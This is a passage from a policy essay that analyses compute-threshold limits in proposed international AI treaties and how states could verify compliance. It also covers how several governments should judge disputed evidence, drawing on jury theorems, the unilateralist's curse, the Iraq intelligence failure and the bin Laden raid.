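The highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest, and Miotti has proposed both. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil recommended a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, with a single international institution allowed to go further. About 18 months later, he proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews further proposals, including a ban above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a ban with no numerical limit on any development that poses an "unacceptable risk". Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, so each drafter has to choose how cautious to be.

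The EU's threshold has much milder consequences. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test its model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can also argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the law is meant to address. The MIRI draft, by contrast, gives an accused country no way to rebut the presumption that an unauthorised run aims at superintelligence. A rough measure is good enough for the EU, where a mistake means some unnecessary testing and paperwork for a company, but it is much less suitable when a mistake could start a war.

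### How many chips it takes to cross the line

The earlier figures for the MIRI limit assumed chips at full speed, but in a real training run they spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve about 40% of their top speed, each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time a cluster needs to reach each limit is then:

| Size in H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
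|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The times Scher and colleagues get are less than half as long, because they assume developers will use less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. The difference doesn't matter much.

Satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips but struggle to identify one with 1,000. To reach 10^27 FLOP within a year, a country would need about 79,000 of these chips in use, compared with about 790 for 10^25 and 79 for 10^24. A government could therefore check compliance with a ban at 10^27 reasonably well from space, but not with a ban at 10^24. However, the limits that are easiest to check from outside also allow the most powerful systems.

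The MIRI draft deals with this by also restricting hardware. It allows no cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and it would take 16 chips two to five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The limit is therefore meaningful if inspectors can find nearly every cluster in the world. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

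Miotti and Aguirre add a limit on computing speed. Miotti's is 10^19 operations a second, about what 10,000 H100s can do, and Aguirre's is ten times higher. A foreign government can use a site's power supply and cooling to judge whether it exceeds the limit, without knowing what the chips have been doing. But this checks only the site's capacity, so a site that never trained a model could still break the limit.

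Verifying a training run's total compute from outside is much harder. Suppose analysts think a site has between 5,000 and 12,500 chips, that the chips achieve between 20% and 50% of their top speed, and that a run lasted one or two months. Multiplying the low figures gives about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the high ones about 3.2 × 10^25. The run would be above Scher's limit and far below Miotti's, but the analysts could not tell whether it had passed 10^25. It's also possible that the chips were serving customers the whole time and there was no training run.

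### What crossing a threshold proves

If a country has accepted a compute limit, a training run above it proves that the country, or a company there, broke the rule. Otherwise, it proves only that somebody did a large calculation. Either way, the run doesn't prove that the resulting system is dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that even if states could reliably confirm that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, they would still need a separate analysis to show that the rule addressed the risk they were worried about.

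Many ordinary systems have already passed the lower limits. Scher and colleagues say that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI gives away. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice Al Ramiah's limit. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10^26, half of Miotti's and Aguirre's limits of 10^27. Epoch also found that the largest training runs were growing four- or fivefold each year. If that continued, the first run above 10^27 would have come around the start of 2026, probably from an American developer, though developers rarely publish these figures.

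None of the models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 has caused anything like the catastrophe the drafters fear. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its chance in each trial is probably below 3/n. With 50 to 100 models, the chance that crossing 10^24 FLOP leads to catastrophe is probably below 3 to 6%. That is well under the 22% a government needed in the earlier example to justify an attack, even one with a 90% chance of success.

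This argument is weaker than it looks, because the developers of the next model to pass 10^24 FLOP will have better methods, so their model won't be a random draw from the same group. Someone who puts the harm of extinction at 10,000 units, which lowered the break-even point to about 0.2%, also won't find 3% reassuring. But that person is relying on a general view of AI risk, and passing the threshold has added very little to the case against the particular project.

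The MIRI draft allows for harmless large runs. Its technical staff may authorise exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including runs above the ban's compute threshold. Whether a run is illegal therefore depends on both its size and whether it has permission. If a developer hides a large run from inspectors, the concealment is a better reason for suspicion than the run's size alone.

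### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Scher and colleagues put the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability at a factor of three each year, which may be too low. Some estimates go as high as 60, especially if they count everything that helps a later developer match an existing model with less compute.

The difference matters for a treaty. Suppose a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today is just dangerous enough to ban. If the compute required falls threefold each year, someone could train an equivalent system with 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. If it falls sixtyfold, this would take less than 14 months. The draft only begins to monitor training at 10^22 FLOP, and 100 chips could finish a run of that size in about three days.

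Even a correct average rate of progress can mislead, because progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design used in nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Governments would have time to adjust the limit if the compute needed fell steadily, but they might have no warning of a jump like that.

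Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. The draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for this, which also covers any further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of those models are free to download. A group that started from one of them could pass the stricter limit in a month with about 100 chips, which is too few for satellites to pick out.

Distillation creates a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, giving it some of the larger model's abilities for much less compute. Inspectors who count only the compute used to train the small model miss most of the compute behind it. Newer systems can also do better on hard problems by using more compute when they answer, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover this either.

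Finally, a developer can split a run between sites. Scher and Thiergart think improvements in distributed training could let several sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together. They expect a country breaking a treaty to choose this method, because chips concentrated in one place would be easier to find. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, which they probably wouldn't. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track the chips than rely on finding secret data centres.

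### Three ways to keep a limit useful

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do this immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lasts only 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. The technical body would also test models trained with less compute than the banned level, to see whether smaller runs were producing more capable systems.

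Lowering the threshold keeps it closer to the amount of compute that is dangerous, but makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how lowering the threshold affects each part of an enforcement system. Inspectors can still monitor the chips they know about, track new chips as they leave the factories, and shut a site down as a last resort. The search for hidden sites fails first, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more of them. Each reduction therefore leaves governments relying more on informers and intelligence, whose evidence is harder to check.

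Another remedy, also in the MIRI draft, is to ban some AI research so that methods improve more slowly. If, for illustration, the ban cut research to a tenth of its present level and progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take about 42 years instead of four. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban might reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

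Research is much harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a study which found that developers produced about half of the inventions behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He notes that researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea will work at full scale, which makes serious programmes easier to detect. He lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, automatic checks of a company's code, and sting operations.

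These measures may be good enough for prosecuting a laboratory at home, but they are a worrying basis for an attack abroad. Article XII of the MIRI draft includes breaches of the research ban among its grounds for force, so a government could in principle justify an attack with evidence about a few people and eight chips. This would bring back the difficulties of judging intentions that a compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

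The remaining option is for a crossing to trigger only an inspection. Suppose an inspection does one unit of harm, through friction and exposed secrets, and has a 50% chance of averting a disaster that would do 100. It is worthwhile once the chance that the project is dangerous passes 2%. A suspected crossing could easily meet that standard while falling far short of the 22% needed for an attack. A threshold used this way can also be low and slightly out of date, because inspectors can often correct the resulting mistakes.

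### Checking with the host's consent

A country that admits inspectors can give them far better evidence than satellites can. Baker and colleagues describe six ways, or layers, for states to check each other's use of AI chips:

| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Reliable records of what each chip did | A country may not trust chips from a rival's suppliers |
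| Taps on the cables between chips | Data to compare with the work the host declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total use, to compare with declared work | Important technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
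| National intelligence | Information the host didn't offer | Other countries can't easily check it |

The people-based layers could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until researchers solve the remaining problems. For the meantime, Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that inspectors could use without seeing any code. The method would limit the capacity of the cables leaving each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still send text to customers, but it couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run.

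Baker and colleagues think that any one of the six layers, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so adding a weak layer doesn't make a strong one less effective. If each layer had an independent 40% chance of detecting a secret run at a declared data centre, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 95%.

But a government planning to cheat would look for the route least likely to be detected. It might use undeclared chips at a site where inspectors have installed no taps or meters. If only the people-based layers worked there, and each had a 20% chance of detecting the cheating, the combined chance would be about 49%. It could be lower still, because these layers tend to fail together. A small, loyal staff is less likely to produce a whistleblower or to give anything away in an interview. The chance of catching a determined cheat therefore depends mostly on how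 well inspectors can find undeclared chips, even if they watch the declared ones closely.

The scheme also has a minimum size, because Baker and colleagues designed it for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would do about 4 × 10^24 useful operations, so a country could exceed the MIRI limit several times over with a run too small for the scheme to cover.

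### When the inspectors aren't sure

Inspectors could use compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips have done and inspectors check that the unrecorded time is too short for a forbidden training run. They might rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that the records are accurate. Even so, inspectors will often find something they can't explain.

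A low threshold makes this accounting much harder. Ten thousand chips do about 1.3 × 10^26 useful operations in a year, so a run of 10^24 FLOP could be hidden if inspectors can't account for 0.8% of them. With a limit of 10^25, the gap would have to be about 8%. With a limit of 10^27, the site couldn't reach the limit in a year even if every chip spent all its time training. Faulty meters, broken chips and bad record-keeping could easily produce a gap of 1%, so under the MIRI limit of 10^24, the operator of a large data centre might often be unable to prove compliance even when it had followed the rules.

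False alarms would also be routine. If the checks wrongly flagged 1% of the world's 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts each year, inspectors would have between three and 13 false alarms a year. If real violations happened once in ten years, nearly every alarm would be false.

The MIRI draft deals with this sensibly at declared sites by requiring the owner to switch off the chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance about what they are doing. Inspectors then make sure the chips stay off. Likewise, a country that discovers a run above the limit on its own territory must report and stop it, and may resume only with approval. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the owner has lost some computing time and can start again. Nobody needs to decide whether a 1% gap proves there is a secret project, because the response is the same for a faulty meter as for a deliberate breach.

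Switching chips off is expensive, so honest owners will object if it happens often. A rival could also raise doubts about a site just to close it for a few weeks. Governments can negotiate over both problems, and a treaty could require compensation for a shutdown that proved unnecessary.

### What does a refused inspection prove?

If a host keeps inspectors out, they can't confirm anything, including that the chips are off. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a refusal indicates a real violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. States could also define the refusal itself as a violation. The second approach is safer because everyone can see that a host has broken its promise to admit inspectors, while states would have to infer that a secret training run exists.

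The MIRI draft sets no specific penalty for a host that refuses an inspection. Its list of breaches that can justify force leaves out the article on inspections, so an attacker would need credible evidence of some other violation. The Executive Council could punish a refusal with sanctions or recommend stronger action, but only if the United States and China agreed.

Either of those two countries can use its vote on the Council to block an inspection of its own territory, so it hardly needs to refuse one. A rival may find the vote suspicious but can't call it a breach, because the treaty gives the country that right.

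Scher points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so nobody knows how states would respond if a host refused to let inspectors in.

In the earlier example, a refusal raised the probability of danger from 2% to 27% if only 5% of harmless projects also refused. A treaty can raise that 5% as well as lower it. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips in declared sites, partly because this makes the chips easier to watch and to disable. A country that cooperates therefore helps possible attackers choose their targets, and the attacks on Iran that followed inspectors' findings will have made other countries more cautious about cooperating. If 20% of harmless projects refused for these reasons, a refusal would raise the probability of danger to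 only about 8%.

Governments could learn more from a refused inspection if they also offered an alternative. A host with military or trade secrets could temporarily switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm this from power readings and a brief visit, without examining any code or data. Few harmless projects would have a good reason to reject both options. If only 1% of them did, compared with 90% of dangerous ones, rejecting both would raise the probability that a project is dangerous from 2% to about 65%. The offer has to be reasonable, because a hospital or an army that depends on the chips might reject a long shutdown for innocent reasons.

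### Should a crossing alone justify an attack?

The MIRI draft comes close to treating a compute threshold as a verifiable trigger, because under its presumption credible evidence of an unauthorised run is a ground for force, though normally only as a last resort.

There is a good case for a firm rule, because everyone knows in advance what will provoke an attack and a frightened or ambitious government has less room to invent a threat. A clear limit can also make crossing it stronger evidence of danger. Suppose 1,000 projects are large enough to cross the limit, and 20 of them are dangerous. Without a rule, all 1,000 might cross, and only 2% of those crossing would be dangerous. If a credible threat of force persuades all but 20 of the 980 harmless projects to stay below the limit, but stops only half of the dangerous ones, then ten of the 30 that still cross, or 33%, are dangerous. Supporters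 can also use the last-window argument for acting before a system is finished.

Even 33% is high enough for only some attacks. It is above the 22% needed when an attack has a 90% chance of success, but below the 40% needed when the chance is 50%, and further below the thresholds for attacking a country that might respond with nuclear weapons. The 33% figure also depends on projects knowing the rule and measuring their own runs accurately. A country that never joined the treaty may see no reason to obey the rule, so its crossing the compute threshold would be weaker evidence.

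A state can also respond to a firm limit as Iran did to Netanyahu's red line, by staying below it while preparing to cross it quickly. It could train many models at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, collect 100,000 chips, and wait. This might be harmless, or it might leave the state seven hours away from a forbidden system. A government that has promised to attack when the limit is crossed may feel obliged to do so over a trivial excess or a disputed measurement, to keep its threats believable.

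Timing is probably the strongest objection. A cluster of 10,000 chips can reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, but the MIRI draft gives a suspected country five days to explain itself. By the time anyone confirms that a run has crossed the limit, it will usually be over and the owner may have moved the finished system elsewhere. An automatic attack on the data centre would then prevent the next run but not the one that triggered it. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, even 100,000 chips would need about ten months, which usually leaves time for less drastic steps, such as demanding an explanation, sending inspectors and insisting on a shutdown. A million chips could reach that limit in about a month, but a site that size would be so conspicuous that governments could start asking questions during construction.

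## Do several states judge the evidence better than one?

Even with a compute threshold, someone has to decide whether a disputed measurement is right and whether crossing the threshold matters. Article XII of the MIRI draft lets one government decide both and then attack. One safeguard is to require several states to agree first. How much this helps depends on how many must agree and whether they judged the evidence independently.

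### Five states and one suspicious project

Suppose five states are watching a foreign AI project. Each has a 10% chance of judging the project dangerous if it is harmless, and an 80% chance if it is dangerous. They judge independently, so one state's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The last column is based on the assumption, used in earlier examples, that 2% of similar-looking projects are dangerous.

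| States that must see danger | False alarms | Real threats caught | Chance of real danger when enough states see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| Two | 8% | 99% | 20% |
| Three (a majority) | 0.9% | 94% | 69% |
| Four | 0.05% | 74% | 97% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% | 99.9% |
| Any number, if all rely on one source | 10% | 80% | 14% |

If any one of several states may act alone, a harmless project is about four times as likely to be attacked as it would be with only one state watching. Requiring a majority to agree leads to fewer false alarms and fewer missed threats than relying on a single state. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of the real threats.

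The earlier thresholds for attacking ranged from 22%, for an attack that would involve small losses and probably work, to 89%, for one on a nuclear power that would probably retaliate. A majority verdict passes only the lower threshold, while agreement among four of the five passes both.

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem, which holds that if voters make their mistakes independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

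Both conditions can fail. A country might make a harmless project look dangerous, as Saddam Hussein did to deter Iran. If each of five states then independently had a 60% chance of being fooled, a majority would be fooled 68% of the time, so a majority vote would be less reliable than one state's judgment.

The last row of the table shows the other failure, in which all five states rely on one source. They are then all right or all wrong together, so no voting rule improves on a single state's judgment, and adding more states would not help.

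Governments often don't know whether their allies are relying on the same source. Suppose there is an even chance that all five governments are repeating one report, and that otherwise they judge independently. If just three or four see danger, the five can't all be repeating one report, and the project is about 59% likely to be dangerous. If all five see danger, the probability is only about 19%, because the most likely explanation is that they are all repeating one mistaken report.

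*When Consensus Acquits* similarly argues that an honest court is hardest to tell from one whose judges have come under someone else's control when the verdict is unanimous. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, where a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal.

### When any one state can act

The top row of the table illustrates the unilateralist's curse, a term from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's model, several agents want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is moderately harmful, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The most optimistic agent decides for the whole group, and the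 larger the group, the more that agent is likely to overestimate the action's value.

More states can hack into a data centre than can bomb one. The unilateralist's curse should therefore be worse for cyber sabotage than for bombing, though many people regard sabotage as the cautious option.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents begin by sharing their data and reasoning. Governments may still disagree afterwards, and some information is dangerous to share. A government can also correct its estimate by considering what it would mean if no other state were alarmed. In the example, one state's alarm raises the probability of danger from 2% to 14%. If that state learns that four equally capable states looked independently and saw no danger, it should lower its estimate to about 0.04%. Even if half of all such projects were dangerous, its estimate should be only about 2%. This calculation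 gives some support to Dipert's view that a government should take the doubts of like-minded countries very seriously.

The remaining remedy is to let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A government may keep believing that an attack is right, but it accepts the decision of an existing institution or a majority vote. If no vote is possible, it can ask itself how a majority would vote. They note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, since height is unrelated to optimism. A majority vote is better because it also corrects individual mistakes.

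It is hard to say which states should vote. If only states able to carry out the attack can vote, the group excludes countries that never acquired the weapons because they thought such attacks were wrong, which makes a vote for force more likely. Millions of people in countries without a vote might also suffer the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a state should have a vote if it intends to attack whatever the result. They leave these questions open.

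The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, but governments don't. Israel and the United States already agreed on most of the facts about al Kibar, so a joint review of the photographs would not have stopped Israel from attacking alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, raises another objection, arguing from history that the world owes a lot to people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had followed the group. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. But Ellsberg's leak is a poor guide to bombing a data centre, which could start a war that no later decision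 can undo.

### Could a veto make mistakes more likely?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring unanimity can fail to protect against false alarms if jurors think strategically, even though it seems the natural rule for that purpose.

If conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror whose impression is that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only when everyone else votes guilty. In that case, the others have presumably all seen signs of guilt, and one contrary impression is weak evidence against theirs, so it seems sensible to vote guilty too. But if every juror reasons this way, a guilty vote no longer means that the juror saw any sign of guilt.

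If four of the five states honestly report seeing a danger, the fifth should put the probability at 95% even if it sees none itself. Suppose all five know this and want to attack whenever the probability exceeds 22%. In equilibrium, a government that sees no danger then votes to attack about 22% of the time. False alarms rise from 0.001% to 0.24%, and the share of real threats caught rises from 33% to 43%. With fifteen such states, false alarms rise to 0.41%, while the share of real threats caught falls to 35%.

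Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a larger jury can convict more innocent people when the verdict must be unanimous, and these figures follow the same pattern. Strategic voting weakens unanimity as a safeguard, but 0.41% is still less than half the rate for a majority of five.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many people did vote for the equivalent of a conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The groups' final decisions fitted the theory less well than the individual votes did. Unanimity might still be worth having if it made people talk until they agreed, but Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that the rule seems to promote discussion less well than some people thought.

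A government has reasons to hold back that a juror doesn't, since its voters and the target will blame it for supporting an attack. But governments are also known to reason like the strategic juror, assuming that their allies must know something they don't. One ally may indeed know more, but if each government assumes this about the others, they could all approve an attack that none of them has good evidence for.

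### Why so many agencies were wrong about Iraq

Before the 2003 war, intelligence agencies in several countries, including some whose governments opposed the invasion, believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if they had reached this view separately, but they mostly had not.

Much of what anyone knew about Iraq was old and came from UN inspectors. A review by retired officials for the CIA found that American analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998, when the inspectors left. The inspectors had reported their unanswered questions to the Security Council, so other countries' analysts were working from much the same list of questions. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reports that the CIA failed to recruit its own spies in Iraq and came to depend on defectors and on questionable material from foreign intelligence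 services. Curveball's reports reached Washington this way.

Iraq's own behaviour was also misleading. Saddam's officials obstructed inspectors even though they had nothing to hide, and an agency with its own satellites and spies would have seen the same obstruction. Collecting intelligence separately protects states against one liar or one forged document, but much less against a suspect who gives everyone the same false impression.

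The US Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think", a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in the 1970s for the bad decisions people make by conforming to what they take to be their group's consensus. The committee saw four of its signs in the work on Iraq: analysts considered few alternatives, gathered information selectively, pressed one another to conform and collectively explained away evidence that didn't fit.

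It found that people recruiting spies had instructions to find out where Iraq's weapons were and how many it had, on the assumption that the weapons existed. The agencies had formal methods for challenging an assumption, such as "red teams", groups told to argue against the prevailing view, but nobody used them to ask whether Iraq had the weapons. The CIA did bring in contractors to examine the aluminium tubes, but they saw only the CIA's information, didn't speak to the agencies that disagreed and finished in a day.

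The October 2002 estimate was designed to be a collective judgement. The drafters circulated a text on 23 September, and analysts from the agencies spent one day going through it together. The drafters did not send it to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced it told the Senate committee that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody outside held a different view. The experts the drafters would have invited may have agreed with them, but the UN's nuclear inspectors already disagreed about the tubes.

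Later critics have doubted that groupthink was the cause. Jervis (2011), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, rejects that explanation and, as in his earlier article, puts most of the blame on how plausible the weapons seemed. Janis was writing mainly about small, close groups whose members want to preserve their unity, whereas the agencies were large, sometimes rivals, and argued for over a year about the tubes. Analysts who had never met could have reached the same wrong answer because they started from the same reasonable belief.

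In Britain, people disagreed even about what the official inquiry had found. Davis and Persbo (2004), in *After the Butler Report*, read Lord Butler's report as blaming groupthink, and found many of its symptoms in the agencies and the prime minister's office. An article on British intelligence published by the CIA says that Butler made no such general finding, and stresses a specific fault, that officials relied too heavily on a few human sources.

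The remedy depends on why the analysts agreed. If they were suppressing their doubts to fit in, a government could protect dissenters and bring in outsiders. If they sincerely shared a plausible belief, outsiders would probably share it too. In that case, it might help more for the analysts to write down in advance what they would expect to see if the belief were false, and then look for it.

Both explanations concern analysts, who may not have been the main problem. Even a well-designed panel can't help a leader who ignores its findings. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the sudden change from earlier assessments to the October estimate suggests, but doesn't prove, undue influence. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) reports former CIA analyst Paul Pillar's argument that most supposed intelligence failures stem from bad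 leadership. He says the agencies' own view of how Saddam would behave undercut the case for invading Iraq.

Congress was supposed to be another check, but its members voted largely on the basis of the agencies' joint estimate, so their approval added very little evidence beyond it. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised the war if it had received correct information.

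### What the Security Council's refusal proves

In November 2002 the Security Council voted 15 to 0 to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and to strengthen the inspections. The following February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution declaring that Iraq had failed to take that opportunity. To pass, it needed nine votes and no veto. Apart from the sponsors, only Bulgaria openly supported it, and France said it would vote against the resolution whatever the circumstances. The sponsors gave up on 17 March without a vote, and the invasion began three days later.

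The Council's sceptics were right that the case was unproven. France, Germany and Russia argued in February that suspicions remained but nobody had produced evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. They wanted the inspections to continue, which was sensible after months of searches that had found almost nothing.

But the sceptics had other reasons to oppose the war. Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars, French and Russian companies hoped to develop its oilfields, and both governments disliked the United States overthrowing regimes on its own authority. The other side had interests too. A commenter on *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* quotes John Abizaid, a retired American general who had commanded forces in the region, as saying "of course it's about oil".

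A country's vote is evidence about the facts only if different facts might have changed it. By March 2003 France had more or less ruled out voting to authorize war in Iraq, and the United States was never going to vote no. The positions of the six undecided Security Council members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) are more informative. Washington lobbied them hard, and Mexico and Chile had valuable trade at stake, but Washington never found the five extra votes it needed. Their reluctance suggests that the evidence did not persuade them, even though they had good reasons to accept it. But they may also have held back because the war was unpopular with their own voters.

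The Council therefore came closer to the truth than the American agencies did, though partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The same interests could lead it to protect a project that really was dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one mistaken member can block an action that would have benefited everyone. If five permanent members had the abilities in the example, voted honestly, and could each block action, they would approve force against only a third of real threats.

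The Security Council's refusal in 2003 also failed to prevent the Iraq war. Under the Council's rules, any permanent member could block authorization, but in practice a powerful enough state could decide for itself. A voting rule reduces false alarms only if the states that lose the vote accept the result.

### How likely was it that bin Laden was there?

Analysts can disagree widely even within one government. In spring 2011, American officials held about 40 intelligence reviews in which they debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes a March meeting at which President Obama heard several estimates of the probability that he was there. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people said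 about 80%, though some gave figures as low as 30 or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have done better. They imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn without knowing which is which has a 60% chance of drawing red, the average of the two, because each urn is equally likely. By the same reasoning, a president who finds several estimates equally credible should average them. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%.

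More credible estimates should count for more. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest figure because it came from a red team told to interpret the evidence sceptically. Leaving it out would raise the average to 78%. They would also ask whether the CIA team leader had become too attached to the theory. Morell's caution came partly from his work on intelligence about Iraq's weapons, which might have improved his judgment or just made him more hesitant.

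The averaging rule assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. In the Abbottabad case they mostly had, and Morell thought their estimates differed because of their past experience. Averaging can be badly wrong when allies have collected their own intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% estimate that a country will attack its neighbour. One discovers large secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other discovers unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew about both discoveries should be more worried than either analyst. If the discoveries are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%.

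An alliance could make the same mistake by voting. If each of these analysts advised a different government, and both governments needed to be 50% sure before acting, both would vote no, even though their combined evidence would justify being well over 50% sure. The governments should share their evidence before voting.

*The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this account of Obama's thinking. It argues that by "fifty-fifty" he meant that nobody knew and he had to decide anyway, and that a figure such as 69% disguises this uncertainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer this kind of worry by separating the estimate from how far new information might move it. An adviser could say, "69%, but a photograph of the man could take it to 99% or 5%," and the president could then judge whether to wait. Their proposal seems useful for a case like Abbottabad, where somebody could in principle take the photograph.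 It is less useful for judging whether an AI system will turn out to be uncontrollable, because we may not know what evidence to wait for.

Bin Laden was there, and American commandos killed him on 2 May, but one outcome can't prove whether 95% or 40% was the better estimate. Obama had also chosen a method that left room for error, since the commandos could see who was in the house. A missile strike on a data centre would give the attackers no similar chance to check what the chips were doing.

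### Six rehearsals of an AI crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots", a RAND exercise that tested how advisers might react to news of a Chinese AI project. The participants played senior American officials at a meeting led by a simulated National Security Adviser. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and that the company wanted the government's support.

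All the players in a run received the same reports, yet their advice differed according to what they thought AGI was. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage saw little time to act and wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Each player's view of the first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might make a crisis with China less stable.

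The exercises used invented intelligence, and six runs can't show how often real officials would choose each course. But they illustrate a problem that better spying wouldn't solve. If half of a panel thinks AGI means a useful office assistant and the other half thinks it means a machine that can dominate the world, the total of their votes on whether China is close to AGI is meaningless. Another worry is that the people who wanted to act fastest would have skipped the procedures most likely to catch a mistake.

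Breaking the question into parts would help, though voting on the parts has its own trap. Suppose three states must decide whether a project is training a very large system and whether that system would be dangerous:

| State | Is it training a very large system? | Would that system be dangerous? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
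| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each claim, but only one state thinks both are true. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The judgement that a project is dangerous enough to stop rests on six claims, and a coalition that voted on each separately could approve an attack even if no member believed all six. To avoid this, it would have to vote on the individual claims to find out where its members disagreed, then vote again on whether the whole case was good enough.

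### How to keep the judgements separate

An alliance has independent evidence only if at least two members collect it separately, through their own satellite pictures, informants or copies of the model. Smaller countries can't afford spy satellites, but they can buy commercial images and hire people to interpret them. Ideally, the second country should form its view before it hears the first country's conclusion. Otherwise it will probably see what it expects to see, as American analysts did with Iraqi trucks.

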